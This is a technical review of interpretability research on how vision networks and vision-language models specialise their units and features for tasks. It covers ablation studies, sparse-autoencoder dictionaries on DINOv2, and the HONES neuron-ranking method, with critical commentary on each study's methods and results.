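In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022) trained a VGG-16 to recognise individual faces and name objects. The architecture did not separate the two tasks before the output. To see whether training had separated them, the researchers ranked units by how much removing them impaired each task, then removed the top 20% for one task and tested the network on both.

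*Competitive Retraining Reveals the Resilience and Reallocation of Functional Specialization* (Miao and Dobs, 2025) reports results for the last convolutional layer, where the separation was especially pronounced. The network had learned 1,714 people and 423 kinds of object. Removing the layer's face units, about 100 of its 512 units, reduced the network's accuracy on faces from 92.54% to 30.45%. Removing the object units reduced its accuracy on objects from 52.34% to 21.19%.

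Removing the face units hurt performance on faces much more than on objects, and removing the object units did the reverse, which is evidence that the tasks use separate units. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation, and they use it in patients with brain damage to argue that two abilities depend on different parts of the brain. The drop on faces from removing face units, or on objects from removing object units, would not be enough, because the researchers chose the units for the damage they cause.

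The two tasks could still share units despite the dissociation. Accuracy on faces was still 30%, about 500 times chance, so the remaining units carried a lot of information about identity. A double dissociation could also arise if every unit served both tasks to varying degrees. Selecting the top 20% of units for each task would then pick out the two ends of a continuum and miss the units in between.

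In one control, Dobs and colleagues found that networks trained only on objects did badly at recognising faces, and networks trained only on faces did badly with objects, which suggests that the two tasks need different features. In another, they tested other visual categories and found separation there too, though the amount depended on the second task.

The combination of tasks can also change which features a network relies on. Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, compared five networks on objects that look like faces. Only the network trained both to identify faces and to categorise objects used face-like features, such as "eyes", to classify these objects as faces.

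### Category-selective units without category labels

Dobs and colleagues explicitly trained their networks to recognise faces. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) looked for specialised units in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet photographs without labels. Its training objective, Barlow Twins, rewards similar outputs for altered versions of the same image while keeping the different parts of the output independent.

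The researchers found the units with a procedure from brain imaging. They showed the network pictures of faces, bodies, scenes, written words and objects, and used a statistical test to identify units that responded reliably more strongly to one category than to the others. In the first fully connected layer, 35.7% of the units were selective for faces, bodies, scenes or words, compared with 14.6% in an untrained network. Selectivity in the untrained network was also weaker and did not hold for a second set of pictures.

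The network had not been trained to classify images, so Prince and colleagues froze it and trained a linear readout for ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The correct category was among the readout's top five guesses for 61.5% of images on average. They then removed all the units selective for one kind of image, across all layers, and measured the change in accuracy for each category.

For the ten categories that depended most on the face units, removing those units lowered accuracy by 53.2 points. Removing the scene units raised accuracy on the same categories by 2.4 points. The researchers selected the ten categories on one set of images and measured the drop on another, so selection alone doesn't explain the large drop. Across all 1,000 categories, the accuracy lost from removing one group of units was almost unrelated to the accuracy lost from removing another, with an average correlation of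 0.02.

The damaged categories are further evidence that a unit's label can be an incomplete description of its use. Removing face units impaired the recognition of several dog breeds, and of seat belts and cradles, which often appear with people. Removing word units most impaired the recognition of insects and of objects such as padlocks and wallets. Prince and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the scarcity of text in ImageNet. Someone who knew only that these units respond to words would probably have expected them to matter for book covers rather than insects.

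The more strongly a category activated a group of units in the intact network, the more accuracy it lost when the researchers removed those units. The correlation between activation and change in accuracy averaged −0.57, but it was close to zero when they removed random groups of the same size. Selectivity for a few chosen categories therefore shows only part of what the units are used for. The full range of what activates them shows more, though most of the variation in accuracy loss remains unexplained.

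### Redundancy and interaction

Several of these experiments removed units in groups because, when units are redundant, the effects of removing each one don't simply add up. Zhou and colleagues removed units from an AlexNet one after another, each time choosing the one whose removal would most reduce accuracy on a given class. Removing five units lowered a class's accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units made almost no difference. This procedure finds important groups but can miss a redundant pair, because removing either unit alone does little damage.

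*Neuron Shapley* (2020) adapts a method from game theory, the Shapley value, which divides a team's winnings among its members. With V(S) for the network's performance when only the units in group S are active, the value of unit i among n units is

φ_i = (1/n) Σ_S [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

The sum covers every group S that does not contain unit i, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such groups of the same size. The formula averages the difference that the unit makes when it joins groups of every size. An invented example with two units shows how this differs from ordinary ablation:

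| Active units | Accuracy if A and B are redundant | Accuracy if A and B need each other |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 90% | 90% |
| Only A | 90% | 50% |
| Only B | 90% | 50% |
| Neither | 50% | 50% |

Removing one of two redundant units does not lower performance, so ordinary ablation makes both look useless. If the units need each other, removing either one lowers performance by 40 points, and the two losses add up to 80 even though removing both units loses only 40. The Shapley value correctly divides the 40 points, giving each unit 20 in both cases. Because the values are the same, learning how the units interact still requires removing them separately and together.

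A layer with 512 units has far too many possible groups of units to test them all, so *Neuron Shapley* estimates the Shapley values with an adaptive sampling algorithm, which made the method feasible for large convolutional networks.

Ablating units singly or in groups can change the conclusion. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) recounts that when Amjad and colleagues repeated the test of class selectivity by ablating units one at a time, they confirmed that selective units were no more important than others. When they removed many units cumulatively, however, selectivity appeared mildly beneficial. Ablation also does much less damage to networks that generalise well than to networks that have memorised their training images, as *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) notes.

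### What a network uses and what it needs

Even a perfect account of interactions would apply only to the network as trained. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* points out that ablation removes a unit from a network that was trained with that unit present. The damage doesn't show whether a network trained without such a unit would have performed any worse.

Miao and Dobs tested this by retraining the face-and-object network with its face units permanently switched off. Accuracy on faces recovered fully, even when the object units were off as well. Removing the object units after retraining damaged object recognition about as much as before, so the network had not simply converted them into face units. The researchers did not identify which units had taken over; they could be another specialised group or many units that each contribute a little. The researchers also disabled units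 in only one layer, so the earlier layers could still compensate.

The face units were therefore essential to the trained network, but the task could be performed without them. Because retraining can let a network recover, Bau and colleagues did not retrain theirs after ablation.

Whether units specialise depends on the tasks and on the size of the network. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) built small networks from two modules of 25 neurons each and gave each module its own handwritten digit. The task depended only on the digits themselves and on whether their parities (odd or even) matched, so the modules had to share only one bit of information. Yet the modules specialised only weakly until the researchers cut nearly all the connections between them. Specialisation was stronger when the two digits were statistically independent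 and when the modules were small.

These are toy networks, and their modules are not single units. But the results make it risky to generalise from one network trained on faces and objects, or one trained on objects and text, to networks of other sizes with other tasks. Béna and Goodman also cite earlier work showing that double dissociations based on removing one part at a time can be misleading, so they checked their ablation results against two other measures of specialisation.

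## DINOv2: which learned features serve classification, segmentation and depth

The face-and-object network learned its two tasks together, so training could set units aside for each. DINOv2's readouts are added after its training, so they can only use what it already represents. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined which features three linear readouts use. One readout names the object in an image, one divides the image into labelled regions (segmentation), and one estimates depth, the distance from the camera to each part of the scene. The study used 32,000 dictionary features from a sparse autoencoder instead of single units.

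### The case for dictionary features

Fel and colleagues give three reasons for not labelling single variables. Many variables are polysemantic, a layer may represent more concepts than it has variables, and the variables may be an arbitrary set of axes, no more meaningful than any other.

The alternative rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that each activation is a sum of a few directions from a much larger set of nearly perpendicular directions. A 768-dimensional space has room for only 768 exactly perpendicular directions, but far more nearly perpendicular ones. Fel and colleagues fit 32,000 directions into such a space with no two having a cosine similarity above 0.066, where 0 means perpendicular.

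The claim that the axes are arbitrary seems to contradict the 2017 rotation experiment, in which random mixtures of AlexNet's units matched far fewer concepts than the units themselves. Both can be right, partly because they concern different kinds of layer. AlexNet's units had passed through a ReLU. DINOv2's 768 outputs for each patch come from the residual stream, a running total to which every block adds its result, with no activation function applied to the total. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) says that such a stream has no privileged basis in principle. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) points out that its individual dimensions can therefore look polysemantic even if there are no more features than dimensions.

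*Off-Axis, On Purpose* notes that trained transformers develop preferred axes in practice, so their axes are not entirely arbitrary. Earlier work attributes this preference to Adam, the standard training algorithm. In DINOv2 the preference is faint at most. Fel and colleagues scored how concentrated each dictionary feature is on a few variables, from 0 for an even spread to 1 for a single variable. Random directions score about 0.20, and the features scored only slightly higher.

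The two findings also come from different comparisons, since Bau and colleagues tested units against random directions rather than learned ones. Directions from a sparse autoencoder scored higher than units on Klindt and colleagues' interpretability index, and directions from k-means, a simple method that groups similar activations, scored higher still. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), however, found that autoencoder features on DINOv3 matched labelled concepts better than k-means did on almost every measure. Learned directions seem useful, but it is less clear which method finds the best ones.

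Fel and colleagues did not test the feed-forward units inside DINOv2's blocks, which do have an activation function, so the question remains open for those units.

### How the autoencoder works

DINOv2 turns an image into 261 lists of numbers, called tokens. Of these, 256 represent patches of the image, one summarises the whole image, and four are registers, extra tokens that belong to no location. In the version Fel and colleagues used, each token has 768 numbers.

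The autoencoder's first part, the encoder, turns a token into 32,000 activations, one per dictionary feature, and sets all but eight to zero. The second part rebuilds the token by multiplying each remaining activation by its feature's direction and adding the results. If the rows of A are tokens, the rows of Z are their feature activations and the rows of D are the features' directions, training looks for

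minimum of ‖A − ZD‖², with Z ≥ 0, at most 8 nonzero entries per row of Z, and every row of D in the convex hull of A

The result reconstructed over 88% of the variance in the tokens.

The last condition addresses a serious weakness of ordinary sparse autoencoders, which is that the features they learn can depend heavily on the random seed. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, trained the same autoencoder four times on the same data, changing only the seed. They matched the features from different runs as closely as possible and averaged the cosine similarity of the pairs. For a common type of autoencoder trained on DINOv2, the average was about 0.5. In one example, the second most important feature for "rabbit" in one run had no real counterpart in another.

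They take 0.5 to mean, roughly, that half of the features reappear in a new run and the rest are replaced. It could also mean that nearly all of them shift by a moderate angle. Either way, a claim about one feature might not hold for the next dictionary.

Fel and colleagues remedy this by making each feature a weighted average of real activations, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. The set of all such averages is the activations' convex hull. This constraint keeps features out of regions where no image's tokens fall, and makes the dictionaries about as stable as those from older methods such as k-means. For DINOv2, they approximated the hull with 128,000 representative activations from 1.4 million ImageNet photographs.

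### Measuring a feature's importance for a task

A linear readout multiplies each token by its weights W, with one row of weights per output, so its outputs are Y = AWᵀ. Writing E for the part of A that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct gives

Y = (ZD + E)Wᵀ = Z(DWᵀ) + EWᵀ

The matrix DWᵀ has one row per feature and one column per output. Each entry measures how well a feature's direction lines up with the weights for that output. Averaging over tokens and leaving out the E term gives the importance of feature i for output j:

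importance(i, j) = mean(zᵢ) × (dᵢ · wⱼ)

This is the amount by which the average output would change if the feature were always zero.

In this invented example, each token consists of two numbers, and there are three features and two tasks. The readout for "rabbit" has weights (2, −1), and the readout for depth has weights (0, 2).

| Feature | Direction | Mean activation | Alignment with rabbit | Alignment with depth | Importance for rabbit | Importance for depth |
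|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0.2 | −1.0 | 2.0 | −0.20 | 0.40 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

Feature 1 matters only for rabbits. Feature 2 is the most important for depth and counts against "rabbit". Feature 3 aligns with depth nearly as well as feature 2 but is half as active, so its importance is less than half as large. A rarely active feature will therefore rank low when importance is averaged over many images without it, even if it is decisive when active.

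The importances for depth add up to 0.56. If the unreconstructed part averages (0, 0.05), it adds 0.10 to the depth output that isn't attributed to any feature. In DINOv2 this part is up to 12% of the variance, but its share of a task's output could be smaller or much larger, because a readout may rely on directions in which tokens vary little. It could also average to zero and still change the output for individual images.

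For a linear readout, this score agrees with several standard measures of importance, which is a good reason to use it. But it measures changes in the readout's output, not in its accuracy. For example, a feature that raises the scores of all 1,000 classes equally changes the output but no prediction.

Ablation can test more directly whether dictionary features carry the information a readout uses. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) ablates features that track a patch's row or column in the image. In a supervised transformer, zeroing the row features lowered the R² of a linear readout for the row by 0.48, to 0.51, and zeroing the column features lowered the R² for the column by 0.29, to 0.72. In each case, the R² for the other axis fell by at most 0.001. In DINO, it fell by up to 0.055, so the row and column features were a little less cleanly separated.

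### What the three tasks use

Fel and colleagues found that the three tasks rely on different features, often with little overlap. Classification uses the largest share of the dictionary, followed by segmentation and then depth.

They suggest that the size of the readout probably explains why classification uses so many features. An ImageNet readout has 1,000 outputs, so its weights can cover all 768 dimensions, whereas the weights of a single-output readout cover only one direction. Naming objects may also require more kinds of information than judging distance. Testing a classifier with only a few broad categories would help separate these explanations. Scholte and colleagues faced the same difficulty with their two-task AlexNet, where the task with far more categories also used more units.

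The researchers also found that the 100 most important features for each task resembled one another more than randomly chosen features did. They interpret this as evidence that each task has its own small region of the representation. Some of the resemblance is unavoidable, though, because features chosen for aligning with the same few weight vectors will tend to align with each other, and the random features were not chosen this way.

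**Classification.** For several ImageNet classes, including rabbit, fox and cat, one of the three most important features was active almost everywhere except on the animal. Fel and colleagues call these "Elsewhere" features. They become inactive when the animal is removed from the picture, so they are not background detectors. To confirm this, the researchers hid random parts of an image in 8,000 ways and recorded the feature's activation each time. Hiding the animal affected the activation most, even though the feature was active on other patches.

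They describe this as a learned negation, roughly "the object is in the picture but not here". A simpler account is that attention copies information about the rabbit to the surrounding patches. The feature might then be inactive on the rabbit itself because the autoencoder allows only eight active features per token, and more specific ones, for ears or fur, may fill all eight places. The masking test can't distinguish between these accounts.

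Elsewhere features can mislead any labelling method that relies on location. Network Dissection would compare the active region with its catalogue and might well label the feature "grass". CLIP-Dissect ignores location, so it would be more likely to label the feature "rabbit".

**Segmentation.** The 50 most important features for segmentation all follow outlines, such as the edges of animal ears, towers or sea urchin spines. This makes sense because the hard decisions in segmentation are at the boundaries between regions. The features also form a tight cluster in the dictionary.

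**Depth.** DINOv2 never received any information about distance in training, but its features support depth estimation well. To find out what the 100 most important depth features respond to, the researchers altered images in five ways and measured how the activations changed. The features fell into three main groups:

- Perspective features respond to converging lines, and changed most when the researchers warped the image or kept only its fine detail.
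- Shadow features respond to soft gradients of light, and changed mainly under a median filter, which smooths shadows away.
- Texture features respond to places where fine detail gives way to smooth areas, and changed under both blurring and the median filter.

People can use all three cues to judge distance with one eye. The groups overlap, since many features responded to several alterations and the median filter affected two of the three groups. Still, altering the images gives better evidence than looking at the top photographs, because a street scene contains all three cues at once.

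Hundreds of other features are active only on the registers. They seem to respond to properties of the whole image, such as lighting, motion blur or artistic style. A method that compares regions can't be applied to these features, because registers don't correspond to locations in the image.

The researchers named all these families by their own inspection, and DINOv2's features are easy to misjudge. In the study by Colin and colleagues, people were most confident about DINOv2, but their descriptions matched its features' images with an average score of 0.259, compared with 0.273 for a supervised transformer of the same size. Mismatched descriptions scored about 0.19.

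### Signs that a sparse sum is too simple

Fel and colleagues took the linear representation hypothesis as a working assumption, but several of their results fit it poorly. Three features are active across the entire dataset and encode whether a token is on the left, on the right or at the bottom. The dictionary's directions are also more crowded together than random ones, although under the hypothesis they should be spread out. Some pairs of features point in almost exactly opposite directions and have opposite meanings, such as white and black shirts or vertical and horizontal lines. These pairs look more like two ends of one scale than two separate concepts.

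The tokens of a single image form a smooth, low-dimensional set that follows the shapes of objects. This pattern remained when the researchers removed position information, so the similar coordinates of neighbouring patches don't fully explain it.

They propose that a token is a sum of several mixtures, each with non-negative weights that add up to 1. One mixture might place the token among the animals, close to "rabbit", another among the colours, close to "brown", and a third among the textures, close to "fluffy". Attention produces such sums because each attention head outputs a weighted average and the network adds these outputs together. The researchers call this the Minkowski representation hypothesis, after the Minkowski sum, the mathematical term for a sum of sets.

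If this is right, a concept is a landmark or a region rather than a direction, and pushing an activation far enough along a feature's direction will take it outside what the network normally represents. It would also be impossible to recover the original mixtures from one layer's activations alone, because different sets of mixtures can produce the same sums.

The evidence is preliminary, as the researchers say. In their most striking result, mixtures of about ten landmarks reconstruct an image's tokens with less error than the autoencoder does. But the researchers fitted the landmarks to each image separately, while the autoencoder uses one dictionary for all images. The dictionary's features may also be crowded partly because the tokens vary much more in some directions than in others, and an autoencoder that minimises error will put more features in those directions.

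### One dictionary for several networks

Dictionaries trained separately on different networks are hard to compare, particularly when two runs on the same network disagree. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* avoids this problem by training one dictionary of 6,144 features for three networks at once: DINOv2, SigLIP (trained on captions) and a transformer trained on ImageNet labels. Each network has its own encoder and its own directions, but each numbered feature is meant to represent the same concept in all three.

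At each training step, a program picks one network i at random, encodes its activations A⁽ⁱ⁾ into shared feature activations Z, and uses Z to reconstruct the activations of every network j:

loss = Σⱼ ‖A⁽ʲ⁾ − Z D⁽ʲ⁾‖

A feature therefore lowers the loss most if it helps reconstruct the activations of all three networks. Reconstructing one network's activations from another's worked better than always predicting the average, but less well than reconstructing them from the network's own activations.

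To measure how widely a feature is shared, the researchers counted how often it is active in each of the three networks and computed the entropy of the three shares. They scaled the entropy so that 1 means the feature is active equally often in all three networks and 0 means it is active in only one. Over 1,000 features scored 1. A second group scored around 0.6, close to the value for a feature that is active equally often in two networks and never in the third (log 2 / log 3 = 0.63).

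The networks can use a feature equally often but on different patches. When a feature was active in DINOv2, it was active on the same patch in both other networks only 27% of the time on average, compared with 34% for SigLIP and 33% for the supervised transformer. DINOv2 therefore differs most from the other two, which fits the perspective and depth features found only there. Other features active only in DINOv2 respond to the corners of box-like objects and the rims of domes. Features found only in SigLIP respond both to a thing and to writing about it.

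Two of the study's conclusions are weaker than they appear. The study concludes that the most widely shared features are also the most important, based on a correlation of 0.63 between how often a feature is active in all three networks at once and how much it contributes to reconstruction. Some correlation was inevitable, because both quantities rise when a feature is active more often. The study also concludes that joint training finds concepts that separate training misses, because only 23% to 38% of the shared features had a close match in a dictionary trained on one network. But ordinary dictionaries change so much from one seed to the next that many features would probably lack a close match even without joint training.

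The method compares what networks represent but doesn't measure which tasks use those representations. Combining the method with the importance score would show whether, for example, depth readouts on different encoders rely on the same cues.

### Are dictionary features easier to understand?

In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations of dictionary features predict the features' activations. They trained three types of sparse autoencoder on three encoders (DINOv2, SigLIP and a supervised transformer) and three image collections, which makes 27 combinations. Each dictionary had 12,288 features. After excluding rarely active features, they examined the 200 with the highest average activation.

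Their program divides each image into 16 squares, and a vision-language model, LLaVA 1.5, describes each square. A language model from Google's Gemma family reads the descriptions for five strongly activating images, together with the feature's activation on each square, and writes an explanation. It then uses the explanation and the descriptions of ten more images, five strongly activating and five random, to predict the activation on every square. The feature's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

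| Type of autoencoder | Share of features active at once | R² for DINOv2 on ImageNet photographs | Score for DINOv2 on ImageNet photographs | Range of scores over all nine combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 50% | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.15 to 0.35 |
| TopK | 20% | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.16 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.98 | 0.43 | 0.28 to 0.43 |

All the autoencoders reconstructed the activations well, but the explanations of their features predicted activations only moderately well at best. Good reconstruction therefore does not guarantee understandable features.

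The low scores are weak evidence about the dictionary in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, where Fel and colleagues allowed eight active features per patch. The TopK autoencoders had nearly 2,500 and the vanilla ones about 6,000. The sparsest type, with about 100, did best overall, so an even sparser dictionary might have scored higher.

Some of the shortfall may also come from the captions, which lose visual detail and tend to be generic. They do carry information, since shuffling them reduced the score to about zero. Sixteen people did the same task for two features, one for branches and one for water. Across 14 images, their scores correlated with the language model's at 0.62, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87, and two features are too few to validate the method.

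Chiaburu and colleagues also report that common measures of a dictionary's quality mostly do not agree with one another or with their own score. One of these measures, the monosemanticity score, averages the similarity of pairs of images, weighted by how strongly both images activate the feature. Their definition divides the weighted sum by the number of all image pairs, so a feature that is active on few images scores close to zero even if those images are identical. That flaw alone could explain much of the disagreement.

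It also affects their comparison of dictionary features with DINOv2's native variables, the most direct test of whether dictionaries help. Native variables had the higher monosemanticity score in every layer examined (0.060 against 0.050 in the last one), but they are active on most images, which raises the score. The dictionary features did better on the prediction test, scoring 0.35 against 0.28 in the last layer. The gap was wider in layer 5, at 0.40 against 0.28, but that comparison excludes 167 native variables whose actual and predicted activations were all zero.

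A pilot experiment in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* generated four images for each of 100 dictionary features and 100 single neurons. The images for a neuron often had less in common than those for a feature.

The advantage in DINOv2's last layer is real but modest, and the comparison is uneven. The 200 native variables tested were more than half of the 384 in this version of DINOv2, while the 200 dictionary features were less than 2% of the dictionary.

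## HONES: which neurons four tasks share in vision-language models

A vision-language model has one output layer for all its tasks, unlike DINOv2, which needs a separate readout for each. Comparing a vision-language model's tasks therefore means comparing the hidden units that each one uses. *From Heads to Neurons* (Wang, Hu and Jiang, 2026) introduced a method for this, HONES (Head-Oriented Neuron Explanation & Steering), and applied it to two models of about seven billion parameters, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

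### Four tasks on the same photographs

In these models, a connecting module converts the image encoder's output into tokens, which a language model processes together with the user's instruction to write the answer. HONES examines only the neurons in the language model's feed-forward layers, not the units of the image encoder. It uses the neurons' activations only at the last input token, just before the model writes its first word. It ranks the neurons by their importance for each task rather than describing them in words.

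Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2025), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, report 352,256 such neurons in LLaVA's language model (32 layers of 11,008) and 98,304 candidate neurons in its image encoder. When they masked the highest-ranked 17% to 30% of the encoder's neurons, LLaVA's descriptions no longer matched the pictures, although its command of language stayed largely intact. HONES can't identify which of those neurons serve which task.

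Wang and colleagues chose 12,000 COCO photographs that people had already annotated for all four of their tasks:

- **Question answering:** the model answers a question about the picture in a few words.
- **Text reading:** it transcribes the text inside a blue box drawn on the picture.
- **Captioning:** it describes the picture in one sentence.
- **Retrieval:** it judges whether each of 50 captions fits the picture. The program ranks the captions by the probability of "Yes".

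Apart from the blue box, only the instruction changes from task to task. Differences between the tasks therefore can't come from different image collections, a problem in comparisons of single-task networks. The researchers used 7,000 photographs to rank the neurons, 2,000 to tune the rescaling described below and 3,000 for testing.

### From attention heads to neurons

The attention step in each layer has several heads, which move different information between tokens. HONES first identifies the heads that matter to a task by replacing each head's output with the average output of the other heads in its layer and measuring how much the task score falls. This procedure comes from *V-SEAM* (2025), an earlier study by the same researchers. The researchers kept the 30 most important heads in LLaVA and the 25 most important in Qwen, because masking more heads lowered scores only a little further.

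The second stage measures how strongly each neuron pushes the model towards the correct answer. A neuron adds its output weights d, multiplied by its activation a, to the running total that the layers pass on. The output layer has a direction for every word or word fragment in the vocabulary. With u for the combined direction of the fragments in the correct answer, scaled to length 1, the neuron's contribution is

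c = a × (d · u)

HONES then disturbs each important head h again and computes the contribution c_h that remains. The neuron's importance is the average fall, with more important heads counting for more:

importance = Σ_h w_h × mean[max(0, c − c_h)]

The mean runs over the images, and the weights w_h add up to 1. In this invented example, the correct answer is "cat", and two heads have weights of 0.75 and 0.25:

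| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with "cat" (d · u) | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Contribution in the intact model | 4.0 × 0.5 = 2.0 | 3.0 × 1.0 = 3.0 |
| Contribution with head 1 disturbed | 1.0 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 2.9 × 1.0 = 2.9 |
| Contribution with head 2 disturbed | 3.2 × 0.5 = 1.6 | 3.2 × 1.0 = 3.2 |
| Importance | 0.75 × 1.5 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 1.225 | 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.075 |

Neuron B favours "cat" more strongly than neuron A does, but its effect hardly depends on the two heads' output. It might favour "cat" whenever someone asks about an animal. Neuron A's effect depends on the heads, so HONES ranks it far higher.

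The score counts only a neuron's direct effect on the output and ignores what later layers do with the neuron's signal. It can also rate a neuron as important when that neuron is inactive in the intact model. If disturbing a head activates a neuron that pushes the output away from the right answer, the neuron's contribution falls from zero to a negative number, and the formula counts this drop as importance. For captioning, the target u combines all the words of the caption, with rare words weighted more heavily, even though the model is about to write only the first one.

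These features also affect where HONES finds important neurons. Most were in layers 10 to 20 or beyond layer 25. Those for retrieval peaked in the middle layers, and those for the other tasks peaked later. Wang and colleagues suggest that retrieval depends more on matching the picture with the text, and the other tasks more on composing an answer. That may be right, but the method would produce some of this pattern anyway, because disturbing a head can't affect neurons in earlier layers, and the important heads for retrieval tend to come earlier than those for text reading and captioning.

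### Masking the top 1%

To test the ranking, Wang and colleagues masked the top 1% of neurons for each task, about 3,500 in LLaVA, and measured the relative drop in that task's score. The table shows the average drop across the four tasks.

| Method of choosing the neurons | LLaVA | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| HONES | 18.38% | 21.91% |
| HONES with random heads | 6.88% | 11.56% |
| HONES without heads | 5.33% | 8.21% |
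| Highest mean activation | 8.89% | 12.02% |
| Most often active | 7.72% | 7.53% |
| Highest activation entropy | 3.61% | 0.51% |
| Random neurons | 1.21% | 1.97% |

Performance fell most on question answering. LLaVA's accuracy dropped from 65.2% to 47.4%, a relative drop of 27.30%, and Qwen's dropped by 36.50%. Retrieval performance fell by only 7.43% and 5.35%. Versions of HONES that left out the heads or picked them at random did much worse than the full method, so choosing the right heads helps.

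The three activation-based methods are weak baselines. Unlike HONES, they don't use the correct answers. The "most often active" ranking counts a neuron as active on an input if its activation exceeds zero on any token. Each picture has so many tokens that a large share of neurons probably count as active on almost every input, so the ranking would barely distinguish them.

The entropy ranking also seems to differ from the method it is based on. *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Choenni and colleagues, 2025) describes that method as choosing neurons whose activity is concentrated in a few categories of input. Wang and colleagues' version favours neurons that are active on about half the inputs for a single task, so its poor result is weak evidence of how well the original works.

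A fairer comparison tests HONES against four methods that take the model's output into account, on question answering alone. The best of the four, a gradient-based method called QRNCA, caused drops of 20.80% in LLaVA and 24.50% in Qwen. HONES still caused larger drops and ran more than five times faster, but its lead was smaller than in the table.

The text-reading figures look wrong, because the three activation-based methods have exactly the same drops in both models: 10.40%, 15.50% and −1.87% (a small improvement). Three exact matches between different models are very unlikely to be chance, and a copying error seems the best explanation. Wang and colleagues' average scores for Qwen are consistent with the repeated percentages, so the problem isn't confined to one table. It doesn't change the main result, because without text reading, Qwen's average drop is still 22.2% with HONES and 10.9%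 with mean activation, the best of the three activation-based methods.

The researchers repeated this test on the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B, where HONES caused an average drop of 19.31% and random neurons 1.24%. They didn't repeat the analysis of shared neurons on that model.

### Task-specific and shared neurons

Each task has its own list of the top 1% of neurons, and a neuron can be in more than one list. Wang and colleagues sorted the neurons into 15 groups according to which of the four lists they were in, then masked one group at a time. Most neurons were in only one list. The next table compares the task-specific group with the shared group whose masking did the most damage, which was the same group in both models.

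| Task | Most damaging shared group | LLaVA: task-specific | LLaVA: shared | Qwen: task-specific | Qwen: shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | questions + retrieval | 5.90% | 10.70% | 14.80% | 26.01% |
| Text reading | questions + text | 6.50% | 9.80% | 9.20% | 12.50% |
| Captioning | questions + text + captions | 6.20% | 14.30% | 7.35% | 16.12% |
| Retrieval | questions + retrieval | 2.72% | 6.30% | 1.80% | 3.41% |

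Random groups of neurons, the same size as the shared ones, lowered scores by at most 2.25%. Wang and colleagues conclude that shared neurons matter more than task-specific ones. That conclusion is too general, because the table shows only the most damaging of seven shared groups for each task. In all eight comparisons, that group was the only one to do more damage than the task-specific neurons.

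The groups also differ in size. The task-specific groups are generally larger, which makes the greater damage from removing one shared group more striking. Removing the neurons shared by all four tasks lowered scores by 0.20% to 5.25%. These neurons may matter little, or there may be few of them. Shared neurons may also be important because they have very high scores, which make a neuron more likely to appear on several lists. Comparing shared and task-specific neurons with similar scores would test this.

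Most of the task-specific groups mainly affect their own task. Masking LLaVA's text-reading neurons lowered text reading by 6.50% and slightly improved the other three tasks. Ablation showed a similar separation in two-task convolutional networks. Qwen's retrieval neurons are an exception, since masking them lowered question answering by 1.95%, slightly more than the 1.80% drop in retrieval.

Wang and colleagues tested each group of shared neurons only on the tasks that share it. They don't report, for example, how masking the neurons shared by question answering and retrieval affects captioning. Testing the other tasks matters because some neurons are essential to everything the model does. Lu and colleagues found that masking just five neurons, three in layer 1 and two in layer 30, made LLaVA stop producing meaningful text on any input. Masking five random neurons had a negligible effect,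 so a comparison with random neurons can't show whether masking a group damages one task or the whole model. The drops from masking HONES's groups were too moderate for such a collapse, but some groups could still contain neurons that most tasks need.

### Question answering as a hub

The shared neurons that do the most damage when masked are always ones used for question answering, which Wang and colleagues describe as a hub for the other tasks. However, masking shared neurons often harms the other tasks much more than question answering. In LLaVA, masking the neurons shared by question answering and text reading lowered text reading by 9.80% but question answering by only 1.30%. Masking those shared by question answering, text reading and captioning lowered captioning by 14.30% and question answering by 1.40%. Only masking the group shared with retrieval had a large effect on question answering.

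One reason may be that question answering is a broad category. Some questions require counting, while others require reading a sign or naming an object, so the task's list may include neurons for many skills, each needed for only a few questions. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that using four coarse tasks can hide such differences. Retrieval also has the same format as a yes-or-no question, so neurons that help produce "yes" or "no" could serve both.

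The researchers looked at single examples to see which words each group of neurons promotes. In a retrieval example, the retrieval-specific neurons promoted words such as "Yes" and "Match", while the group shared with question answering promoted "trains", "tracks" and "rural", which described the picture. This is some evidence against the idea that the shared neurons handle only the yes-or-no format, but one example per task is too little to be conclusive.

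Captioning was the only task whose most damaging group involved three tasks. The researchers suspected the photographs, all of which contain text because they came partly from a text-reading dataset. They covered the text with plain patches and repeated the masking:

| Group masked | LLaVA: text visible | LLaVA: text covered | Qwen: text visible | Qwen: text covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions + text + captions | 14.30% | 4.37% | 16.12% | 7.68% |
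| Questions + captions | 5.00% | 11.00% | 6.10% | 13.25% |

When the text in the images was covered, the neuron group that includes text reading mattered much less for captioning, and the group without it mattered more. This is probably the most informative experiment in the study, because it changes one feature of the images while keeping the task the same. The result also means that the neurons two tasks share depend on the images, so a list of shared neurons from one image collection may not apply to another.

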